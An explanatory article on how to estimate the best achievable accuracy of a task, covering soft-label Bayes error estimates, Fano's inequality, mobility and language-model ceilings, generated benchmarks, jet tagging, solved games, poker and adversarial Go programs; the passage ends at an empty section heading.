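Many tasks, unlike sound exam questions, include items with more than one plausible answer. Readers disagree about whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another, and a single X-ray may fit two diseases. To estimate the Bayes error on such a task, researchers usually ask many people about each item and treat the share who give each answer as that answer's probability.

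### The soft-label estimate

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed a very direct method for questions with two possible answers:

1. Several annotators label each item.
2. The share who choose each answer becomes the item's soft label.
3. The smaller share is the error rate of the best guess on that item.
4. The average of these smaller shares is the estimated Bayes error.

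As a formula,

estimated Bayes error = (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the share of annotators who chose the first answer on item i. If there are more than two answers, the error on each item is 1 minus the largest share.

The calculation needs only the soft labels, not a model or the items, so a hospital could use its doctors' stated confidence without releasing patient records. If the soft labels are exact, an estimate from 1,000 items is within about 2 points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

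### Why a model can beat an annotator

Suppose a test has three items, on which 50%, 90% and 100% of people choose the more popular answer. The key for each item is the answer of one randomly chosen person.

| Share choosing the more popular answer | Best guess is right | Another random annotator is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
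| Average | 80% | 77.3% |

The best possible score is 80%, but one annotator predicting another's label scores only about 77%. On the second item, an annotator holds the minority view one time in ten, and then usually loses the mark. A model that has learned the majority view always predicts the majority label, so it beats a typical person by almost 3 points without having better judgement.

The optimum depends on how the testers made the answer key. If they used the majority vote of five people instead of one person's label, the best guess on the second item would be right 99% of the time, and the optimum for the test would rise to 83%.

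Agreement between annotators gives a rough range for the optimum. If A is the share of items on which two random annotators agree, and there are two possible answers, then

A ≤ optimum ≤ [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2.

For the three items, this gives a range of 77% to 87%. The range is wide, but two annotators per item are enough to estimate A without bias if they answer independently.

The best possible score can be well below 100%. In *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019), people judged which of two chains of related concepts was more natural. They disagreed so often that always predicting the majority preference would score only 70.1%. A model that scored 69% on that task would therefore be close to the best possible score.

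### Too few annotators make the ceiling too high

When opinion is evenly divided, ten annotators will often split 6–4 or 7–3 by chance. The formula then gives an error of 40% or 30%, although the true figure is 50%. Averaged over all possible splits, the estimated error is about 38%, so the best possible accuracy appears to be 62% when it is really 50%.

These mistakes don't cancel out, because a chance split in either direction makes one answer look more popular than it is. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the estimated error is never too high on average. With only one annotator per item, the estimate is always zero.

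| Annotators per item | Estimated error, true split 50/50 | Estimated error, true split 90/10 | Estimated ceiling for the three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 37.7% | 10.0% | 84.1% |
| 50 | 44.4% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 10.0% | 81.3% |
| No limit | 50% | 10% | 80% |

Almost all of the bias comes from closely divided items. Ushio and colleagues showed that if m people label an item and the true share for one answer is q, the bias is at most the smaller of q(1 − q) / (m|2q − 1|) and √(π/2m). The bias shrinks at least in proportion to the number of annotators on a clear item, but halving it on an evenly divided item takes four times as many annotators. A team with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on the items that divided the first few annotators.

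Ishida and colleagues showed that the bias disappears if the truly more popular answer on each item is known, because the error can then be estimated by averaging the shares of annotators who chose the other answer. Nobody usually knows this, but the annotators can be split in half, with one half choosing the answer and the other half showing how often it is wrong. The estimated error is slightly too high on average because the first half sometimes chooses the less popular answer. For the three items with ten annotators, this method gives a ceiling of 79.8% and the plain formula gives 84.1%, while the true optimum is 80%. Reporting both estimates would require no extra annotation.

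### When the soft labels come from a different process

Using more annotators won't correct the estimate if they did a different task from the people who made the answer key. Ishida and colleagues ran into this problem with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. They used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images. They grouped the ten classes into two in four different ways and estimated the Bayes error each time. In all four cases, the Vision Transformer, a leading image model, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum.

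Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test images. Its error rose on a fresh set of similar images but stayed below the estimated minimum. The better explanation is that the two sets of labels came from different processes. The creators of CIFAR-10 had found the pictures by searching for terms such as "cat", shrunk them, and asked people only to remove mistakes. The CIFAR-10H annotators had to name the object from the shrunken image, which is harder, so they disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn from CIFAR-10H, its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimated minimum.

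The result was similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. A fairly simple network had an error of 3.85% when scored against newly collected human labels, while the estimated minimum was 3.48%.

Ushio and colleagues found a way to correct soft labels that are too confident or not confident enough. It needs one additional label per item, from the process that the test is really about. The method has three steps:

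1. Sort the items by soft label, from lowest to highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with new probabilities that never fall along the list and are as close as possible to the additional labels (0 or 1), measured by squared error.
3. Put the new probabilities into the formula for the Bayes error.

Suppose six items have soft labels of 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.70, and their additional labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third and fourth labels are in the wrong order for a rising sequence, so the method averages them. The new probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error drops from 37% to 17%. Six items are far too few in practice, because the new probabilities follow the labels too closely. The guaranteed limit on the estimate's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so halving that error can take eight times as many items.

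This procedure, called isotonic calibration, works if the original soft labels rank the items correctly, even if every number is wrong. Calibration alone isn't enough, as Ushio and colleagues show. Suppose a picture always determines the answer and half of the answers are "yes". A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, because "yes" is right half of the time. But the formula would give a Bayes error of 50%, when the true value is zero.

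The true Bayes error of real data is unknown, so the researchers tested the methods by replacing a known share ρ of the labels with coin flips. This changes the Bayes error from e to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)e, and a good estimate should change to match. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the labels, were among the best methods on most datasets. The theory covers only questions with two possible answers.

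Both research teams also applied their methods to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), using reviewers' average scores as soft labels and the final decisions as the additional labels. Ishida and colleagues estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. The data only show how well an average score predicts the committee's decision, so Ushio and colleagues seem wrong to describe the Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. Someone who had also read the papers and the discussions could perhaps predict the decisions better, and the estimates don't measure whether the decisions were right.

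### Real uncertainty, carelessness and missing expertise

The soft-label estimate counts every minority answer as real uncertainty, but some are careless mistakes. If annotators answer a two-option question at random 10% of the time, the estimated Bayes error for the three items rises from 20% to 23%, which lowers the ceiling to 77%. Having too few annotators has the opposite effect and makes the estimated ceiling too high.

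Some of the best evidence comes from inference tests such as SNLI. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About two-thirds were items from SNLI and a similar test, MNLI, on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The rest came from αNLI, which asks which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

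To exclude careless annotators for the SNLI and MNLI items, the researchers gave applicants an entry test of five easy questions, which 40% failed, and later blocked 14% for poor work. One in ten of the remaining questions was a hidden check on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Experienced annotators still got only about 92% of these checks right, so when several percent of annotators disagree with the majority, they may simply have made mistakes.

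A separate panel of 100 people then labelled 200 random items from each test.

| Items | Majority changed with 100 labels | Second panel's majority matched the old key | Second panel's majority matched the first panel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI, all development items | 10.6% | 88.5% | 97% |
| SNLI, contested items | 25.0% | 77.5% | 94% |
| MNLI, contested items | 31.8% | 66% | 86% |

The larger panels resolved some of the original disagreement. Three of the five original annotators had said that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that this didn't follow. Other items stayed divided. Exactly half of the annotators thought it followed that a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise was "falling to safety".

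The second panel also helps estimate the best possible score when the answer key is the majority vote of 100 people, because few predictors could estimate the first panel's views better than another 100 people like them. On the contested MNLI items, the best possible score is probably between 86% and 93%. The best model in the study scored 63.5%, so most of its errors were avoidable, even though the items were selected for disagreement.

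Small groups of annotators can hide uncertainty as well as exaggerate it. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) describes an item about whether thousands of people come to see a museum's wax models. The original annotators all said the text didn't settle this. Of at least ten new annotators, 73% agreed, but 23% thought it followed from the text, some because museums usually attract crowds. If those are the true shares, five annotators would all say the text doesn't settle it about a fifth of the time.

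When large panels split the same way on an item, the split is unlikely to be due to chance, but people can share a mistake. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), 82 of 100 annotators took an advance in technology to imply an advance in electronics, although there are other kinds of technology. A soft label of 82% is therefore a poor estimate of the probability that the inference is valid, even though it is a good prediction of what people will say about this item.

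Asking annotators to explain their labels helps separate mistakes from defensible differences. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain each label and then judge whether each explanation supported its label. Labels without a valid explanation count as errors, and when two different labels both have valid explanations, the disagreement counts as real variation. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors but did worse than people.

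*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) notes that disagreement can also come from missing context or from annotators' beliefs and expertise. The cause determines whether more information would raise the best possible score. A 60/40 split on whether a joke is offensive could mean that everyone is unsure, or that 60% of people are certain it is and 40% are certain it isn't. In both cases, the best possible accuracy at predicting a random person's answer is 60%. But in the second case, a model that was also told who was answering might get nearly every label right.

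Estimating the best possible diagnostic score from how much doctors disagree may give a figure that is too low or too high. If ten general practitioners split 6–4 over an X-ray, a specialist may still see the answer clearly. If all ten call a spot harmless and 10% of such spots turn out to be cancer, the formula gives an error of zero even though the doctors are wrong 10% of the time. Calibrating the doctors' confidence against biopsies or later outcomes gives a better estimate, but it is still the best score for someone who knows only the doctors' confidence. A model that finds something in the image that they all overlook could exceed it.

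### Fano's inequality

Entropy offers a second route to a ceiling, which is useful when there are too many possible answers to estimate the probability of each one. Fano's inequality states that

H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1),

where H is the entropy in bits that remains after seeing the input, K is the number of possible answers, e is the error rate, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Suppose someone has guessed the answer and you want to tell them the true one. You first say whether the guess is right, which takes h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, you say which of the other K − 1 answers is correct, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Together these messages settle the answer, so their average length can't be less than the original uncertainty about it.

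With four options and 1 bit of entropy, the inequality gives a minimum error rate of 18.9%, so accuracy can't exceed about 81%. A predictor can reach this limit when one option has a probability of 81% and the other three have 6.3% each. The best possible accuracy is also always at least 2^−H, which is 50% here. It is exactly 50% when two options have a probability of 50% each and the others are impossible. An entropy of 1 bit is therefore compatible with any best possible accuracy from 50% to about 81%.

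Applying the inequality to each item separately gives a tighter limit, as *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) shows. Suppose half of the items have a certain answer (0 bits) and the other half have four equally likely answers (2 bits). Applying the inequality to the average entropy of 1 bit gives a limit of 81% accuracy. Applying it to each item gives 100% for the certain items and 25% for the others, for an average of 62.5%, which is the best possible score. With two possible answers, the item-by-item limit always gives the exact Bayes error.

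If soft labels are available, it therefore makes sense to calculate the Bayes error directly and use Fano's inequality as a check. Small panels also bias the Fano estimate, because entropy calculated from a handful of annotators is too low on average.

### How predictable are people's movements?

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known use of Fano's inequality. It analysed three months of mobile phone records and concluded that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical person's location 93% of the time.

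They divided each person's record into hours and noted the nearest phone tower for each hour. A tower covered about 3 square kilometres on average. For a typical user, about 70% of the hours had no calls and so no location. The researchers kept the 45,000 users with the fewest gaps and extrapolated their entropy to a complete record, a step they had checked on 100 people with hourly data. The typical entropy was 0.8 bits, compared with 6 bits for someone who moved at random among 64 towers.

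With H = 0.8 bits and K = 64 possible places, Fano's inequality then gives a lowest possible error of about 7%, or a ceiling of about 93%. The ceiling depends on how many places count as possible. With the same H, it would be 90% for 10 places and 95% for 1,000. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) raises the same problem for product recommendations.

No algorithm in the study reached 93%. Guessing the person's most common location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time.

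Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, objected that most of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. They used location data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study. With hourly intervals and areas about the same size as in the phone study, the estimated ceiling was 95.5%, but predicting that people would not move was right 88.3% of the time. For predicting where people would go next, regardless of how long they stayed, the ceiling fell to 71.1%, and a simple predictor based on the current place was right 39.8% of the time.

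Both ceilings can be right because they apply to different questions. Shorter intervals would raise the first towards 100%, because hardly anyone changes location within a minute. A ceiling on predicting movement therefore means little without the time interval and the size of the areas.

A more serious problem is that some models have beaten the calculated limits. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the limits with actual predictions on three sets of location data. The version of the Markov chain shown here predicts the next place from the last two.

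| Data collected in | Calculated limit | Markov chain | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 50% | 47% | 76% |
| Lake Geneva region | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Beijing | 43% | 40% | 70% |

They also report that an earlier team had calculated a limit of 88% and then reached 91% with a Markov chain. If a model scores above a limit on the same task and luck isn't the reason, the limit is wrong.

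The entropy estimate is the most likely source of the problem. All of these studies used a method from file compression, named after Lempel and Ziv, which looks for repeated sequences of places. If long sequences keep recurring, the entropy is low. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that the estimate approaches the true entropy very slowly and is usually too high, especially for short records with many places. An entropy estimate that is too high makes the ceiling too low. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) likewise found that the method fails for series that are hard to predict.

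Kulkarni and colleagues mostly blame long-term patterns, which the compression method misses and neural networks can learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the Lake Geneva data even a Markov chain with a memory of two places beat the limit. Fano's inequality holds for any set of probabilities, not only for processes without long memory, as they claim, so the error must come from the numbers people put into it. In the published version of the paper, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) call the method of estimating the limit "erroneous".

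The 93% figure still appears in recent work, such as the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). It is best read as a rough estimate for one time interval and one size of area. Overestimating the entropy makes the ceiling too low, while Fano's inequality usually makes it too high, and nobody has shown which error is larger in the phone data.

### Does entropy cap a language model's reliability?

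Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applies similar reasoning to every task a language model might do. The paper defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y),

where X is the prompt, Y is the target answer, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the prompt, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. I(X;Y) is the reduction in uncertainty, known as mutual information. Majumdar proves that no model can exceed this ceiling, whatever its size or design. A model sees only the prompt, so its output can't contain more information about the target than the prompt does.

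The proof is sound, but "reliability" here means the share of uncertainty that the model's output removes, which is very different from the share of answers it gets right. For the lamp that lights at random on 80% of trials, R* is zero, although anyone can be right 80% of the time. In a large test made up of items like the three above, with "yes" and "no" equally common overall, R* would be 51% and the best accuracy 80%. A model that gave the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question would have perfect reliability by this definition, because anyone could recover the truth by reversing its answers.

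Tasks with many acceptable answers are a bigger problem. If a program can be written in ten equally likely ways, there are 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which one the reference solution uses, but a model can still pass the tests every time. Majumdar recognises this and says that for code, answers that do the same job should count as the same answer. The same argument applies to creative writing, which the paper treats as having a permanent ceiling below 100%. People write very different stories from the same prompt, but a judge who accepts any good story could give a model full marks. There is a ceiling below 100% only if judges disagree about which stories are good, so it should be measured from their ratings rather than the entropy of the text.

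The paper's most useful idea is to divide the remaining uncertainty into two parts. One part comes from missing context, such as a test result in a medical case or a clear specification for a program, and supplying that context can remove it. The other part is subjective and would remain whatever the prompt contained. A developer can use this division to decide whether to look for better inputs or accept the ceiling. The boundary may move, since uncertainty about a reader's taste looks subjective until the model has seen a hundred of that reader's ratings.

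The evidence that tasks have different ceilings is indirect. Majumdar compares top scores on benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing, along with an index of how close the leading models' scores are. The leading models have similar scores well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks, while the top scores are near 100% on the mathematics benchmarks where the leading models score similarly. The theory predicts this pattern, but inconsistent judges or a shared weakness in current models would also produce it. The paper doesn't estimate H(Y | X) for any of these benchmarks.

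Researchers could test the claim on a particular task by collecting several independent expert answers to each prompt and grouping the ones that a grader would treat as equivalent. If the grader accepts only one group per prompt, the shares of experts in each group are soft labels, and the largest share estimates the best possible accuracy on that prompt. If the grader accepts several groups, disagreement among the experts doesn't by itself lower the ceiling.

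## Checking against tasks whose optimum is known exactly

Soft-label and entropy estimates of the optimum are hard to check, because nobody knows the true optimum of a real dataset. Researchers can calculate the optimum for some tasks, either because they generated the data from known probabilities or because the task is a game that a computer has solved. They can use these tasks to test methods of estimating the optimum and to measure how far a leading or superhuman system is from it.

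### Data from a known generator

Suppose a program draws pictures at random, half of them shirts and half coats, and can calculate how probable any picture x is under each class. The chance that x is a shirt is then

P(shirt | x) = p(x | shirt) / [p(x | shirt) + p(x | coat)].

The best classifier labels an image "shirt" whenever the likelihood ratio, p(x | shirt) / p(x | coat), is above 1. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the threshold moves up or down. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other classifier can catch more shirts while mistaking the same share of coats for shirts. Testers therefore know the optimum at every threshold without training anything.

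Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, built image data in this way. They used normalizing flows, neural networks that turn random points from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution into pictures through reversible steps. Because these steps lose no information, the Bayes error is the same for the pictures as for the original points. For two equally common classes with the same spread, the Bayes error is 1 − Φ(d/2), where d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 4, the error is 2.3%. Doubling the spread halves d and raises the error to 15.9%, so the researchers could make a dataset almost as hard as they liked.

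They generated imitations of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), each with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Good image networks came close to the optimum on the easy versions but fell clearly short on the harder ones. On the standard imitation of Fashion-MNIST, newer designs did much better than older ones, but even a Wide-ResNet, which was nearly the best model on the real dataset, was well short of the optimum.

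Theisen and colleagues also used the Bayes error of each imitation as an estimate for the original dataset. This worked less well.

| Dataset | Bayes error of the imitation | Lowest error achieved on the original by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.80% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |
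| EMNIST, 62 letters and digits | 16.4% | 24.0% |

On 6 of the 11 datasets Theisen and colleagues tried, a model had already beaten the estimated minimum error. The difference on Fashion-MNIST could be luck, but on CIFAR-10 the best model made about an eighth of the estimated minimum number of errors, too large a difference to be luck with 10,000 test images. Theisen and colleagues stress that the estimates rank the datasets in roughly the right order of difficulty, which may be useful but doesn't make the estimates ceilings. The calculation is exact for the imitation of a dataset, but there is no obvious way to tell how well it applies to the original.

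Generated data can also show how much data an estimation method needs. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tested several methods that use labelled examples without soft labels. The tests used two-class problems made of clusters and spheres, with 2,500 simulations for each. The most accurate method classifies each example by its nearest neighbours and estimates the Bayes error from how often this is wrong. It needed at least 1,000 examples per class for 95% of its estimates to fall in a band less than 5 points wide, and 2,500 when each example had just four features. Even a small greyscale picture has hundreds of features, so these methods are unlikely to give a useful ceiling for image tests.

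### The dispute over jet tagging

Particle physicists have argued about whether a generator can reveal the optimum for real data. Collisions in the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. A jet tagger is a classifier that identifies what a jet came from, such as a top quark or an ordinary quark or gluon. Taggers had improved for a decade, and physicists wanted to know how much better they could get.

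In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) trained one generator on 10 million simulated top jets and another on 10 million ordinary ones. Each generator produces a jet one particle at a time, so the probability of a jet is the product of the probabilities of its particles. The researchers then trained leading taggers on newly generated jets and compared them with the likelihood ratio, which is the optimal tagger. At a threshold that kept half of the top jets, the best trained tagger let through about one ordinary jet in 550, while the likelihood ratio let through about one in 3,300.

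All the taggers performed similarly, so anyone who saw only their scores might have concluded that they had reached the limit. The gap would also be barely visible in accuracy, which at this threshold, with equal numbers of both kinds of jet, is 74.91% for the best tagger and 74.98% for the optimum. The gap matters to physicists because ordinary jets vastly outnumber top jets, so a sixfold reduction in false alarms would make rare events much easier to see.

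Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, disputed that real jets have such a gap. They found an even larger gap with an improved version of the same kind of generator. But when they used flow matching, which moves random points smoothly into place and doesn't round off the particles' momenta, the best tagger came within a factor of two of the optimum.

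To find out which generator was misleading, the researchers treated the flow-matching jets as the real data. They trained the particle-by-particle generator on these jets, whose optimum they could calculate, and checked whether it led to the same optimum. The particle-by-particle generator made top and ordinary jets look far easier to separate than they were.

A calculation shows how a small error in a generator can have this effect. Pang and colleagues consider two classes with ten-dimensional Gaussian distributions, whose means are 0 and 1 in every dimension. At a threshold that accepts half of the second class, the best classifier also accepts about one in 1,300 of the first. If a generator shifts the means to −0.1 and 1.1, that rate falls to about one in 13,500. Yet the shifted data look so similar to the originals that the best possible test, given one example of each, would pick out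 the shifted one only 59% of the time.

Overfitting probably caused the error in the jet generator. The generator probably memorised combinations of particles from its training jets, which gave top and ordinary jets distinctive quirks. The likelihood ratio uses these quirks, but a tagger can hardly learn them. When Pang and colleagues trained the generator on fewer jets, the apparent optimum rose by orders of magnitude, while the taggers' performance changed much less.

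The taggers in the original study did fall far short of the optimum for the jets they were given. The mistake was probably to assume that the original jets had the same optimum. The evidence against a sixfold gap is fairly strong, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. A classifier could partly distinguish the flow-matching jets from the originals, so, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge, this generator may have blurred details that a better tagger could use. Realism isn't a sufficient test of a generator, since the particle-by-particle jets were harder to distinguish from their own (rounded) training data and still gave the wrong optimum.

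Koller and Reyes-González (2026), one of whom worked on the original study, extended it in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*. They found much smaller gaps for jets from W, Z and Higgs bosons, some of them nearly closed. They accept that the result can depend on the generator and don't give a definitive value for the limit.

### Solved games

Games avoid this problem because their rules are known exactly. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play guarantees a certain result against any opponent. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, describe three degrees of solving a game:

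- **Ultra-weakly solved:** the result of perfect play is known, but not necessarily how to achieve it.
- **Weakly solved:** a strategy is also known that achieves this result from the start of the game.
- **Strongly solved:** the result is known for every possible position.

"Checkers Is Solved" (Schaeffer et al., 2007) weakly solved checkers (8 × 8 draughts), which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer and his colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game to calculate the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forwards from the start until every line of play that mattered reached a known result. They found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

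Their program Chinook was already much stronger than every human player by 1996, but in the 11 years between then and the proof, nobody could say whether it was perfect. The best human players may have been close to perfect. Marion Tinsley, the greatest player in the game's history, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

Even a program that follows the solution doesn't always get the highest possible score. It never loses, but if the opponent makes a mistake, the solution may not contain the winning reply. A player who sets traps could win more often against fallible opponents. Anyone who claims that a program plays a game optimally should therefore specify whether they mean a guaranteed result or the best average score against particular opponents.

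In chess, endgame tables use the same backward method. They give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A tester can give thousands of these positions to a program that has no access to the tables, and count the moves that turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. If the program makes such a mistake in 30 of 10,000 positions, its error rate is 0.3%, and the tester needs no stronger player to judge it. But this rate applies only to endgames. Chess as a whole has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and a program may make more or fewer mistakes when the board is full.

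### How near perfect were the poker programs?

Poker gives the clearest comparison between beating people and playing perfectly. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports the exploitability of Cepheus, a program for a two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Exploitability is how much a program would lose on average to an opponent who knew its strategy and played the best possible reply. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

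Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the standard stake) per game. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play would be too short to detect such a small loss. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds because of luck, so the average result would have a standard error of 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. At 95% confidence, the player could only detect a loss above 1.64 × 0.64 = 1.05 thousandths.

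The researchers then compared earlier programs with Cepheus. The table gives average losses in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to its worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 26 | 276 |
| Polaris 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 11 | 135 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9 | 37 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 1 |

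Polaris was further from optimal play than its results suggested. It narrowly beat professional players in 2008 and lost only 22 thousandths of a big blind per game to Cepheus, which plays almost perfectly. But the right opponent could have won 235 thousandths per game from it, more than four times the 50 that a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Someone who folds every hand loses 750. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than earlier programs did, although the right opponent could have won much more from it than from them.

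Cepheus won so little from such flawed programs because it plays safely and doesn't try to exploit its opponent's weaknesses. Match results are also very noisy. Even after 100,000 ordinary games, the 95% confidence interval is 31 thousandths, larger than any gap in the first column. For more precision, the researchers had the programs play each deal twice, swapping positions the second time.

People did worse than these programs. Visitors to a website played Cepheus. The researchers ranked the regular players on half of their games and scored them on the other half. The best fifth lost 87 thousandths per game. These players were not necessarily professionals, so the top human level is probably closer to perfect than that.

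### Why an Elo rating doesn't measure the distance to perfect play

Chess and Go programs usually have Elo ratings, which come from the results of games. If one player is rated D points above another, their expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points corresponds to a score of 91%, and a lead of 800 to 99%. A program rated 800 points above the world champion is therefore superhuman, provided that the rating rests on enough games against suitable opponents.

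The scale has no fixed zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of the predictions. It also has no set rating for perfect play, so placing a perfect player on it would require knowing how that player scores against players already rated.

Suppose perfect play in chess leads to a draw, and a program is rated 800 points above the champion. If the program lost 2% of its games against a perfect player and drew the rest, it would score 49%, and the perfect player would be rated about 7 points higher than the program. If it lost half of its games and drew the rest, it would score 25%, and the perfect player would be rated about 190 points higher. We can't tell from the champion's results which is true.

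Elo also assumes that one number can predict a player's results against everyone. This is often a good approximation among ordinary opponents, but it fails badly when an opponent specialises in beating one player, as the figures for Hyperborean 2009 suggest.

### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they don't play Go well. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

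KataGo lost too often to be a perfect player. Under the usual rules a game of Go can't end in a draw, so one colour must have a winning strategy, and a perfect player who took each colour equally often would win at least half of its games against anyone. KataGo's rating didn't reflect this weakness because strong players don't normally play in a way that exposes it.

The weakness has also been hard to remove, persisting in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks belonged to the same general class as the old ones.

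KataGo is still superhuman on average, but a developer who wants to claim that a program is nearly perfect should search for the opponent that does best against it. A failed search is weak evidence for the claim, because a better attacker may exist, and only a calculation like the one for Cepheus can rule that out.

### When the optimum takes too much computation

An optimum can exist and still be impossible to reach. Suppose a pseudo-random generator controls the lamp from the earlier example, which lights on 80% of trials. The generator is a program that calculates a random-looking sequence from a secret 128-bit number, the seed. The predictor knows the program and the results of all past trials.

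Each trial gives at most 0.72 bits of information about the seed, and about 250 trials are almost certainly enough to identify it. A predictor with unlimited computation could try every seed, keep the one that fits, and predict every later trial correctly, so the optimum is then 100% by definition. But there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, and a computer that checked a trillion trillion of them per second would need about 11 million years to try them all. Unless a flaw in the generator allows a shortcut, nobody will do better than 80%.

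*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a way to describe this gap. Instead of considering every possible predictor, it considers a limited family V, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain size. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting Y from input X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without the input. The usable information is the difference:

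I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V includes every possible predictor, the usable information equals the mutual information. For the pseudo-random lamp, the record of past trials then contains 0.72 bits of information about the next trial. If V includes only predictors that a real computer can run, the log loss is 0.72 bits with or without the record, so the usable information is zero. Majumdar's reliability ceiling, which uses mutual information, would be 100% for this lamp, although no practical model could remove any of the uncertainty.

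Processing an input can't add mutual information, but it can make the information easier to use, as decrypting a message does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* says that computation can "create usable information" in this way. In a more everyday example from *Data Checklist* (2024), models learn more easily from embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, than from counts of short word sequences. A practical ceiling can therefore rise when someone finds a better representation or algorithm, even if the data stay the same.

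The result depends on the model family V, so anyone who reports it has to name V. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses linear models to measure how much text helps to forecast a series of numbers. For these models, with squared error as the loss, usable information is R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. If R² rises from 0.60 to 0.65 when the model also gets the text, the text adds 0.05. A result of zero would mean that a linear model can't use the text in that form, though a larger model might still learn something from it.

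### When the learner has too little data

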